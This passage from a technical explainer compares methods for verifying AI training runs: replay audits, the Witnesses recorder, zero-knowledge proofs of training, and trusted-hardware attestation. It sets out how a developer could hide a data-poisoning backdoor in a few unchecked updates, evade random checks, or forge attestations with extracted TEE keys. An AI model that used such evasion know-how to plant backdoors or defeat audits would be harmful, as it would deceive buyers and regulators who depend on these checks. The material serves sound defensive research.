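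Replaying only the steps most likely to be false would take less computation. To test this, Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how unusual their reported loss and weight changes were. They tampered with 15 steps by quadrupling the learning rate, and 9 of these landed in the most suspicious 15% of the ranking. When they skipped 15 updates instead, only one ranked that high. In a smaller model, focusing on suspicious steps cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with a raised learning rate, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the tampering to decide how many steps to check, which a real verifier couldn't do.

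These results cast doubt on Proof-of-Learning's rule of checking the largest weight changes, since a skipped update doesn't produce one. A careful attacker would also try to make a poisoned step look ordinary. For most of the Gensyn run, each step used about 4.7 million tokens, so 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would fill only about 5% of one step. If putting them all in one step were enough to plant a backdoor, auditors could replay all but one of the 80,957 steps and still miss it.

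## Can each training step be recorded and spot-checked as it happens?

Replaying a training step months later requires a saved checkpoint to start from and a machine that rounds numbers the same way. A developer can avoid both problems by repeating the step immediately on the same machine, before the old weights and optimizer state are gone. Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, does this with a recording program that runs alongside the training, writes a short signed record of every update, and immediately repeats a small random share of the updates. The verifier receives the chain of records, called a tape, and doesn't have to repeat any training.

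### What the recorder does

The recorder first writes down fingerprints of the starting weights, the starting optimizer state and the code for a single update. It also includes a number that the verifier accepts for only one attempt. It then handles each update as follows:

1. Record fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. Let the trainer run the update, then record fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
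3. Hash these entries and the previous record with a secret value, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that the trainer cannot predict. If it is no higher than a chosen limit p, run the update again using the declared code and data.
4. Compare the two results. The optimizer states must match in full, and so must the fingerprints of the weights. Also pick one weight at random and write both versions of it on the tape.
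5. Sign the record and replace the signing key with a new one derived from it.

The trainer has to commit to the result of an update before learning whether the recorder will check it, so the trainer cannot cheat only on updates that will go unchecked. Replacing the key each time prevents someone who steals the current key from rewriting earlier records.

The verifier checks the signatures and confirms that each update started from the weights and optimizer state that the previous update produced. It then computes the fingerprint of the delivered model and looks for it on the tape. The whole check takes longer for longer runs but needs only a small, fixed amount of memory.

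### Why a few sums can stand for all the weights

Recording billions of weights at every update would be far too slow, so the recorder reduces each row of weights to a smaller set of weighted sums, called a projection, and hashes only those sums.

Suppose a row has three weights, a, b and c, and the recorder keeps the sum 3a + 5b + 2c. Changing only one weight changes the sum, but a cheat could add 5 to a and subtract 3 from b without changing it, because 3 × 5 − 5 × 3 = 0. The recorder can catch this edit by also keeping a + b + 4c, which rises by 2. To keep both sums unchanged, the cheat would have to change all three weights, for example by −9, 5 and 1. In general, if the recorder chooses the coefficients at random and keeps l sums, a hidden edit must change at least l + 1 of the row's weights.

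This is why the recorder also compares one weight at random. An edit that the sums don't detect has to change many weights, and the more it changes, the more likely the random comparison is to find one. Training on undeclared data normally changes most of the weights, along with the optimizer state, so a replay should expose it almost every time.

A direct edit to the weights, designed to leave the sums and the optimizer state unchanged, is harder to catch. Liu and Sharma's security theorem covers this worst case, but the guarantee is weak. If a hidden edit must change at least g of the model's N weights, and the trainer makes k such edits in separate updates, the theorem says only that

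chance of escape ≤ (1 − p × g/N)ᵏ

plus a negligible term for breaking the cryptography. Suppose g is 100, N is 2 billion and p is 1%. The guaranteed chance of catching one edit is then 1 in 2 billion, and even 100,000 edits would raise it only to about 1 in 20,000. The real chance could be much higher, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

The evidence that the fingerprint catches such edits therefore has to come from experiments. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its predictions on chosen passages without changing the sums, which a trainer can see on the tape. The fingerprint registered every edit they reported, because rounding left small differences in the sums. Edits that greatly changed the predictions on the chosen passages also made the model's predictions on ordinary text worse. These results are encouraging, but they cover one kind of attack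 on one small model, and the researchers were not trying to plant a backdoor with a rare cue.

### The odds of catching a false update

If a replay always exposes a false update, k of them all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False updates | Chance of detection if the recorder replays 1% | Share it must replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
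| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 69 | 50% | 4.2% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |
| 459 | 99% | 0.65% |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. In a run of 80,957 steps, like Gensyn's, 299 false updates would be less than 0.4% of the total, and a 1% check would still very probably find at least one. But if the trainer needs only a few false updates, the same check would probably miss them all.

The chance of catching the corruption also does not rise as training continues. Xia and colleagues point out that a corrupted model can carry its corruption forward through valid updates, because each update correctly follows from the altered weights before it. The trainer therefore has to get past the check only during the steps that introduce the corruption.

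### Putting the poison in a few updates

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection whenever enough data is altered for meaningful poisoning. Their result depends heavily on the altered data being spread evenly over the run, as it was in their tests. If a developer puts 250 poisoned documents into 250 different updates, randomly checking 1% of updates has about a 92% chance of catching at least one. The chance falls to about 10% if the developer puts 25 documents into each of 10 updates, and to 1% if all 250 go into one update.

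One update can easily hold all the poisoned examples when batches are as large as Gensyn's. The attack might work less well that way, since one update moves the weights only a little, however much poison it contains. But before the recorded run, a dishonest developer could try different arrangements of the examples on a test model and choose the one that needs the fewest false updates, a number the buyer would have to guess.

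The trainer could also keep repeating the training run until the checks miss every false update. Liu and Sharma argue that at a 1% check rate this would take an average of 100 full training runs. That is roughly right for a trainer with 459 false updates, but a trainer with 10 would escape detection on the first attempt about 90% of the time. The one-attempt number is meant to prevent retries, and the verifier would treat an abandoned run as a failure. But long runs also crash for innocent reasons, so a buyer would need a strict rule for restarts.

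Replaying more of the training steps would improve the chance of detection. A buyer worried about ten false updates could ask for 26% of the steps to be replayed, which would give a 95% chance of catching at least one and add about a quarter to the computing. The same chance of catching a single false update would require replaying 95% of the steps, bringing the total computing to almost that of training the model twice.

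### What the experiments measured

Liu and Sharma tested Witnesses on GPT-style models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. With a 1% check rate, their reference run for a model of 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer than usual and used at most 11% more memory. They had split this model across two GPUs, and the recorder could do much of its copying while the GPUs exchanged data. They measured speed over 100 million tokens of training, whereas Gensyn trained its smaller model on 400 billion.

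The experiments tested detection by replacing declared data with undeclared data, adding data, or removing it. Detection rates matched the predictions almost exactly. Witnesses did better than the statistical approach of Choi and colleagues, which could not reliably detect added data. However, Choi and colleagues' full protocol also replays suspicious segments, so comparing witnesses with its statistical tests alone may be unfair.

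Liu and Sharma also compared Witnesses with saving the full training state and replaying from it. They took this approach from Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia's *Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (2026), which also checks updates at random. They found it much slower than Witnesses on a model with 100 million weights, and they say it requires a lot of resources from both trainer and verifier. For a model with 2 billion weights, saving a copy at each of 80,957 steps would take nearly 2 petabytes of storage, because the weights and a common type of optimizer state take about 24 gigabytes per copy at four bytes per number.

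Full copies let a verifier compare every weight after a replay, which would expose an edit that doesn't show up in the sums. But they don't improve the odds of catching a few false updates, because the verifier still has to pick the right steps to replay.

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, reduces the number of checkpoints that must be stored. It commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data with a single Merkle root, then keeps only the segments that the random draw selects, so it never has to hold more than one pass at a time. This would save less storage for a large language model that goes through most of its data only once, because a single pass could be nearly the whole run.

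Nobody has shown that Witnesses works for a frontier model trained on tens of thousands of chips. Liu and Sharma measured how its overhead grows with model size and expect it to remain practical, but the largest model they tested is tiny by commercial standards. They report no tests with reinforcement learning. The design may suit reinforcement learning better than a method that needs a complete dataset in advance, because the recorder fingerprints each batch only when the trainer uses it. The tape would then show which answers and scores went into an update, but not whether the model produced those answers or the developer scored them by the agreed rules.

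### Looking up a text on the tape

Once a verifier is satisfied that the tape contains all the updates, the tape can be used to check whether particular texts were in the training data. The recorder fingerprints every run of L consecutive tokens in the data. If L were 5, a sentence of eight tokens would have four fingerprints, one starting at each of the first four tokens. A novelist can fingerprint her book in the same way and look for matches.

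This improves on one fingerprint per document, because moving a comma changes only the few fingerprints whose tokens include it. It would still miss a translation or a thorough paraphrase.

What a buyer can check depends on how much the developer discloses:

| What the buyer has besides the tape | Confirm what the training data was | Confirm that a text the buyer holds was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and procedure | Yes | Yes |
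| Weights only | No | Yes |
| API only | No | No |

A bank with only the weights could use this to confirm that its private test questions were not in the training data, so that the model's score on them is meaningful, but it could not confirm the developer's description of the rest of the data. A customer with only an API cannot do either, because connecting a model to a tape requires the weights.

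Liu and Sharma's public website partly fills this gap. It compares the fingerprints on a tape with those of known text collections and shows what percentage match. A developer with confidential data may not welcome this, since anyone who has both a text and the tape can find out whether the text was used.

These answers are only as reliable as the check for false updates. A 100,000-word novel would fit easily into one large batch. If the developer trained on it in a single false update, checking 1% of updates would miss this 99 times out of 100, and the novelist's search would find nothing.

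### What the buyer still has to trust

The verifier needs the complete starting weights and optimizer state. If training starts from another company's model, Witnesses proves nothing about how that company trained it. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer cannot hide much in the starting state because the verifier can inspect it, but auditors who inspect weights often miss planted behaviours. A buyer would therefore also want a tape for the earlier model.

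Each update must also use no information except the weights, the optimizer state and the declared batch. Otherwise the trainer could put poisoned documents in the program that performs the update, and every replay would match. Liu and Sharma capture the compiled program and limit its size, which rules out hiding an entire pre-training dataset there. A few hundred documents are much easier to hide. With the vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens used in their tests, 250 documents of 1,000 tokens would take up only about half a megabyte uncompressed. The verifier needs to see only the program's fingerprint, so a cautious buyer should also ask to read the code.

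The recorder is a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine. The hardest assumption for a government to accept is that the trainer cannot extract its keys or workings. A trainer who did so could sign a tape for a training run that never took place. To test the scrambling, Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent based on Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a convincing false tape. The agent tried for eight hours and failed. They acknowledge that this was not a full professional security audit. The leaders of an AI company could assign expert staff and stronger models to the problem for months.

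Other designs don't let the trainer's machine choose which steps are checked. In the protocol of Xia and colleagues, the provider first seals all its records, and the auditor then uses a number from a public source of randomness to pick the steps to replay. Their prototype generates this number locally instead. The protocol needs no secret recorder, but the provider has to keep checkpoints and let the auditor see the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes capturing evidence with network taps, then replaying random samples on computers with no outside connection.

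Liu and Sharma also describe a cryptographic substitute for the scrambled program. Their security proofs assume that the recorder does its hashing and checking inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly. This would be slower, but its security would not depend on the trainer not understanding the code.

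## Can cryptography prove a training run without revealing it?

With Witnesses, the verifier has to trust a scrambled program on the developer's machine. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The developer trains the model and computes a proof of the training run, which the verifier can check without seeing the data or the weights. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI company as the prover and a government agency as the verifier. The agency follows the protocol but may try to learn the company's secrets.

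A proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, if someone without the secret could convincingly imitate the whole exchange given the verifier's random questions in advance. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the real exchange that they couldn't have learned from the imitation. A real prover can't cheat this way because it must commit to its answers before it sees the questions.

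### Turning training into equations

The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the starting weights, then expresses each update as equations between whole numbers. These numbers belong to a finite field, so they run from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p and wrap round at p. Weights are usually fractions, so most systems scale and round them.

The toy model with a single weight w, which moves a tenth of the way towards the average of each batch, shows what such an equation looks like. If W is the weight counted in tenths, and the batch contains two numbers a and b, the update from W to W′ must satisfy

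10W′ = 9W + 5a + 5b

Starting from W = 0, the batch {2, 4} gives W′ = 3. Other batches give the same result, so the proof must also show that a and b are the items the commitment fixes for this step.

An update to a real model needs billions of these equations. They cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how each weight affected the error, and the resulting changes to the weights.

### Checking a huge sum with a few questions

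Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is a sum:

C[i, j] = A[i, 1]·B[1, j] + A[i, 2]·B[2, j] + …

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum like this without adding up the terms. For example, the formula f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + 4y + xy takes the values 2, 6, 5 and 10 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover claims that these values add up to 23. Let p be 101.

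1. The prover adds up the values over y only and sends the result, g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 8 + 7x.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 15 = 23, then picks a random x, say 10. This gives g(10) = 78.
3. The prover puts x = 10 into the formula and sends h(y) = f(10, y) = 32 + 14y.
4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 32 + 46 = 78, then picks a random y, say 4. This gives h(4) = 88.
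5. The verifier checks that f(10, 4) really is 88.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 24. The line 8 + 7x would fail the first check, so the prover sends a false one, such as 8 + 8x. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. At x = 10 it gives 88 instead of 78. To match that wrong value, the prover has to send another false line, such as 32 + 24y. At y = 4 this gives 128, which wraps round to 27, and the last check fails because f(10, 4) is 88. The prover avoids detection only if one of the random numbers falls where a false line crosses the true one, and the chance of that is at most about 2 in 101. Many real systems use a p of around 2²⁵⁵, which makes the chance negligible.

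Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. The verifier needs the formula's value only at one point, in the last step. The commitment lets the prover reveal that value and prove that it is genuine. As Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *zkLoRA*, the original sumcheck protocol leaks some information about the formula, so zero-knowledge versions add masking. The prover can also replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of its own messages, which produces a proof that anyone can check later.

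One sumcheck can check a whole matrix product. The verifier tests a random weighted combination of all the product's entries, which will almost certainly be wrong if even one entry is wrong. Checking a random sample of entries would probably miss a single error.

Some functions don't reduce neatly to addition and multiplication, such as the one that turns negative values into zero. For these, the prover uses a public table that pairs each possible input with its correct output, and proves that every pair used in training is in the table. Each pair is encoded as a number. The verifier picks a random β and checks that

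Σ 1/(β + s) = Σ m/(β + t)

The left side has one term for each pair s used in training. The right side has one term for each table entry t, where m is the number of times training used that entry. A pair from outside the table adds a term to the left side that the right side cannot match, except at a few values of β. With a 16-bit number format, the table needs only 65,536 entries.

### One proof for the whole run

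The proof also has to show that each update started from the weights the previous one produced. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a system called Kaizen. After each update, the developer commits to the new weights and proves both that the update was correct and that the proof covering all earlier updates was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run. It is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many updates there were.

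A proof of the whole training run catches tampering that random checks can miss. With Kaizen, a developer who added undeclared poison to even one update would have to prove a false equation. To avoid that, the developer would have to put the poison in the committed data, the starting weights or the declared procedure.

### Proving that something was left out

Once a proof has shown that training used only the committed data, a developer can prove that a book was not used by showing that its fingerprint is not on the committed list. One way to do this is to sort the fingerprints before building the Merkle tree. In the four-document example, the order would be 34f1b141 (the recording), 52a0412d (the thesis), 605d83fa (the recipe) and 8f434346 (the poem). Suppose a novelist's book has a fingerprint that begins 5b. It would fall between the thesis and the recipe, so the developer can prove it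 is absent by showing that those two are next to each other in the tree. The developer also has to prove, once, that the whole list is in order.

This reveals the fingerprints of two other documents. The cryptographers Micali, Rabin and Kilian devised zero-knowledge sets, which avoid this. In effect, every possible fingerprint has its own place in an enormous tree, and the prover shows that one place is empty without revealing anything about the rest.

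*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses zero-knowledge sets to compare two private datasets. For example, a bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a model on stolen customer records, but showing the records to an investigator might break privacy law. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records, and the company publishes a commitment to its training data. Afterwards, the company proves that it trained on the committed data, and an auditor checks whether any training record is in the bank's set without seeing the contents of either dataset.

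Each comparison adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size. At that rate, checking a billion training documents would take about 52 days on one machine and produce 20 terabytes of proofs, which is feasible because many machines could share the work. Proving the training is much harder, and the thesis does this only for linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models, with at most 23 input values per record.

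The protocol also uses separate commitments to the training data for the proof of training and for the comparison, and nothing yet ensures that both contain the same data. A dishonest company might train on the stolen records and submit different ones for comparison. Sharma names fixing this as the highest priority for future work.

Even a flawless protocol will miss near-copies, because the comparison looks for exact matches. If the company adds one cent to every customer's balance, no record will match, and the proof that the datasets do not intersect will be valid even though the model will have learned almost the same things as it would from the unaltered stolen records. For text, the two sides could agree to remove punctuation and capital letters before hashing, or compare short overlapping passages, as Witnesses does, but paraphrases would still go undetected. A developer could instead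 prove that no training document is too similar to a protected one, by some agreed measure. But comparing 1,000 protected books with a billion documents one pair at a time takes a trillion comparisons, and the proof would have to cover all of them.

### What the proofs cost

The largest models for which anyone has proved training steps are fine-tuned ones. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them, so there is less to prove. Liao and colleagues built a system for proving this kind of fine-tuning, later renamed VeriLoRA.

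| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues | Updates, in batches | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All updates so far | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per update |
| VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | A low-rank fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step |
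| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A whole low-rank fine-tuning run | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems ran different networks on different hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, which collected the last two sets of figures in November 2026, reports that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Its own tests of VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion weights showed slowdowns ranging from 5,000 times for short texts to 11,100 times for long ones.

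One reason is that the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Proving one step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software works through the model one layer at a time. Another reason is that proofs based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, while GPUs train models with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

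Even so, a government could already prove a small, sensitive fine-tuning job this way. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps in their audit experiments. At VeriLoRA's reported speed, proving that many steps would take three to six days on one GPU, plus the time needed to link the steps together. But Gensyn's pre-training run took 28 days on 48 GPUs, and a thousandfold slowdown would turn that into about 77 years.

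Approximations that make training easier to prove can make the model slightly worse. Those used in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

The software that checks the proofs can have mistakes too. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* tested a reworked version of zkLLM, a system for proving a model's answers, and found that a proof still passed after someone changed the model's weights, because the code had not tied the weights to the claim. A buyer would therefore want independent experts to review the verifier's software before relying on it.

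### Proving something about the result instead

Kaizen, VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* all prove that the developer carried out the training steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves only that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, so the amount to be proved doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

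Besides cost, they were concerned that a prover who chooses the random seed can bias a model while carrying out every step correctly, as the imaginary company Snoogle did with its loan model. Proving that the trained model is close to the best possible one limits how much a biased seed can change the model. However, the method works only for convex problems, where the error is shaped like a single bowl with one lowest region. The error of a large language model has many separate low points, so being near one of them doesn't show that training was honest.

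A faster option is to link a model to an approved dataset without proving the training steps. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) does this for datasets that an authority has signed, and can generate a proof in less than a second. The paper describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its current state without the claimed data. Even if that is right, the proof shows only that the data was included. A hospital could use it to show that a model learned from approved patient records, but not that the developer added no other data.

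### A plan for the largest models

For frontier models, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of training. For a $100 million training run, that would be $50 trillion. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to between 2% and 10%. Their plan has four stages:

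1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of one complete training step. The description itself stays private.
2. During training, the developer's GPUs fingerprint six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Separate devices fingerprint the data passing between machines.
3. Once the developer can no longer change these records, the auditor picks steps and values at random.
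4. The developer repeats the chosen calculations and proves in zero knowledge that they match the fingerprints.

The auditor should ideally own the devices on the network. Without these devices, the developer could invent consistent records for a training run that never happened. The devices can't monitor data that passes between GPUs inside the same machine, and Peigné and colleagues have no finished solution for this.

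Unlike earlier systems, the proposed system would prove the arithmetic that the GPUs actually did, including the rounding. This rules out the ordinary sumcheck protocol, which needs sums to come out the same in any order. The auditor would instead check 4,605 random entries of each large matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of missing all the errors is more than 99%.

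The 2–10% figure is an estimate for a model with 405 billion weights. Most of it comes from making the GPUs' calculations exactly repeatable, which added 1.6–8.2% when Peigné and colleagues measured it on eight GPUs with a model of 7 billion weights. They estimate that fingerprinting would add another 0.5–1.5%, assuming faster software than they have now. Some common ways of dividing a model among GPUs would add more.

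Their estimate is much lower than the earlier one mainly because the auditor checks so little. Proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest ten of these full checks and about 10,600 smaller ones, for a total of $326,000. Proving every step in full would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. Proving 1% of the steps would cost $14 million and be no better than a 1% check with Witnesses at catching a single poisoned update.

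The same system could prove claims about the data's content. The auditor would draw a random sample from the committed dataset, and the developer would prove how many sampled items a public classifier flags. This might catch some near-copies that exact matching misses, but it is much too coarse to find a few hundred poisoned documents. Even if the classifier flags nothing in a sample of 10,000, a dataset of a billion documents could still contain nearly 300,000 that it would flag.

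Peigné and colleagues estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how each weight affected the error. Nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a complete language model using the GPUs' own arithmetic. They say a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the protocol.

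The plan also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. Both are increasingly important in frontier AI. GPUs also occasionally make errors without reporting them, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size, and a single error looks the same as deliberate tampering. An auditor may therefore fail an honest developer unless some errors are tolerated, which would let a dishonest developer hide tampering among them.

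### If the cryptography itself is weak

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

Many proofs of training, including VeriLoRA's, use commitments that are binding only if nobody can solve a particular problem about points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who could solve it might be able to open one commitment to two different datasets. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from a US government advisory that curves of about 256 bits, which include VeriLoRA's, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident because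 the advisory's recommendations largely repeat older guidance.

Hash-based proof systems build their commitments from Merkle trees. Their security depends on a cheat being unable to find two inputs with the same hash, so a weakness in elliptic curves would not break them. In a test on one block of a language model, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that a hash-based version cut the time to produce a proof by about a third and the time to check it by 60%, but the proof was about seven times larger. The two versions also used different number fields, which may explain some of the difference. The paper found no hash-based system that can handle a large language model from end to end.

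A developer has to choose between the two kinds of commitment before training, but a government may not ask about the data until years later. If someone has broken the curve by then, a dishonest developer could open the old commitment to a dataset with the incriminating documents removed.

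## Can trusted hardware and signed records take the place of proof?

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow because they don't require the verifier to trust any machine. A buyer who is willing to trust a chip maker can instead rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it ran. This can provide evidence about every training step for perhaps 10% more computing time. But anyone who extracts the signing key from one of these chips can sign false statements, and researchers did this in 2025 with less than $1,000 of equipment.

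### How remote attestation works

On recent servers, the protected area can hold a whole virtual machine, which is a software computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's owner never has, so the owner can run the program inside but shouldn't be able to read or alter it. NVIDIA's recent AI chips extend this protection to the GPU.

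A verifier elsewhere can check what such a machine is running through remote attestation:

1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The verifier sends a random number, so that the prover can't reply with an old statement.
3. When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the verifier's number and anything the program has added, such as the fingerprint of a file.
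5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with that of the code both sides agreed on.

Changing one line of the code changes the measurement. The GPU signs a report on its own configuration, but it must be paired with a CPU that has the same kind of protection. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software on many servers, describes the CPU as the trust anchor of the pair. A verifier who can't trust the CPU's signature therefore can't rely on the GPU's report.

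### From a filter to a set of weights

Suppose a government agency wants a coding model trained only on text that has been through a particular malware filter. The developer could run three protected machines, each of which signs the fingerprints of its code, its inputs and its outputs:

| Machine | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Raw dataset | Filtered dataset |
| Training | Filtered dataset and starting weights | Finished weights |
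| Serving | Finished weights | Answers to customers |

The agency checks the three signatures and confirms that each machine's output has the same fingerprint as the next machine's input. It never has to see the data or the weights.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system covers data processing, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where a dishonest owner could change a record after the machine had fingerprinted it. The system therefore fingerprints each record when it is read for training.

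Training usually reads records in random order, so the system combines their fingerprints so that the order doesn't affect the result. One simple way is to treat each fingerprint as a very large number and add them up. In the four-document example, the total would be the same whether training read the poem first or last, but altering the recipe would change the total.

The system added less than 11% to the time of common operations. That figure probably excludes the slowdown from the protected hardware itself, because the design goal was low overhead compared with other protected computing on the same machines.

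If the hardware is sound, this is much stronger evidence than a random check of 1% of updates, because an attested program handles every update. A developer who slipped 250 undeclared documents into an update would have to change either the dataset's fingerprint or the program's measurement. As with Witnesses, the agency would still need to check the training code and the starting weights. It would also need to test whether the filter catches anything, because attestation only shows that the filter ran.

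### Is the served model the checked one?

A customer with only API access can use attestation to check which model is answering. The serving machine hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in its signed statement. The customer compares this with the hash that an auditor published after testing the model. The statement should also contain the public key used for the customer's encrypted connection. Otherwise the provider could show a statement from a machine running the audited model while a different machine wrote the answers.

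Balan and colleagues describe a cryptographic alternative in which the provider commits to the weights and proves in zero knowledge that each answer came from them. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Few customers would wait that long. Attestation needs no separate proof for each answer, and its main continuing drawback is that the protected hardware runs slightly slower.

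### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Training took 10–13% longer in the usual 16-bit format and 24% longer in one 8-bit format. For a model with 41 billion weights, a 16-bit training step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. When serving a model, well-configured software lost 1–3% of its speed, but some standard software lost 30–40%.

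The calculations themselves barely slow down. Nearly all the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found the same pattern on the newer B300, where large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed but serving a model lost 13–27% of its speed. In one test, changing a single scheduling setting recovered more than half of that loss.

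These figures are a big improvement on those in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), which reported that protected training steps on four GPUs took an average of 8.68 times as long as unprotected ones. The newer chips can encrypt traffic on the direct links between GPUs with little loss of speed, which probably explains part of the difference.

Both Blackwell studies come from companies that sell protected computing, and neither tested training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid point out that the protection blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to go through the CPUs. A frontier run on tens of thousands of chips could therefore slow down by much more than 13%. Yin and Wang add that the buyer can't yet attest the software that controls the links between GPUs within a server, so the evidence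 doesn't cover the whole machine.

### When someone extracts the key

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack, announced in October 2025, that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. With a stolen key, they could sign false statements for any machine. They ran GPU jobs with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

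Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attack defeats the latest protections from all three chip makers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack came weeks after two others. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

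The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they designed the protection for data centres whose operators keep intruders out. This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents a server and worries about other tenants, but much less so for a government that suspects the developer. A developer that owns its data centre has both kinds of access, so its chief executive could send an engineer to get a key.

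In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggested that this hardware might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Six months later, TEE.fail weakened that argument by showing that defeating the hardware could take little effort.

A buyer can make cheating harder by controlling where the training happens. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now accept statements only from specific processors they know are in secure buildings. A government could likewise require a developer to train in a data centre run by someone else, and list the approved processors in the contract. The developer would then need an accomplice at the data centre to cheat. This works less well if the data centre's operator owns part of the developer.

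The buyer should also collect the signed statements during training. Someone who stole a key two years later could then forge new statements but couldn't change the ones the buyer already holds. The same precaution would help if Valsorda is right that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are no longer safe, because many attestation and software signatures depend on them.

### Following a signed claim

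A developer can also sign records without special hardware. Tan and colleagues divide the claims worth signing into two groups. Training claims cover the data, code, software packages, settings and type of chip used to make the model, along with the times and logs of the run. Release claims cover what a customer needs to know to use the model safely, such as whether the file contains code that runs when someone opens it, what security scans found and which permissions the model needs. The release claims go into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the model's components. Governments have begun to request such lists.

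Suppose the developer in the four-document example has just finished training and wants to tell a buyer which data it used:

1. The training job hashes the finished weights and gets a fingerprint that begins 9c4e.
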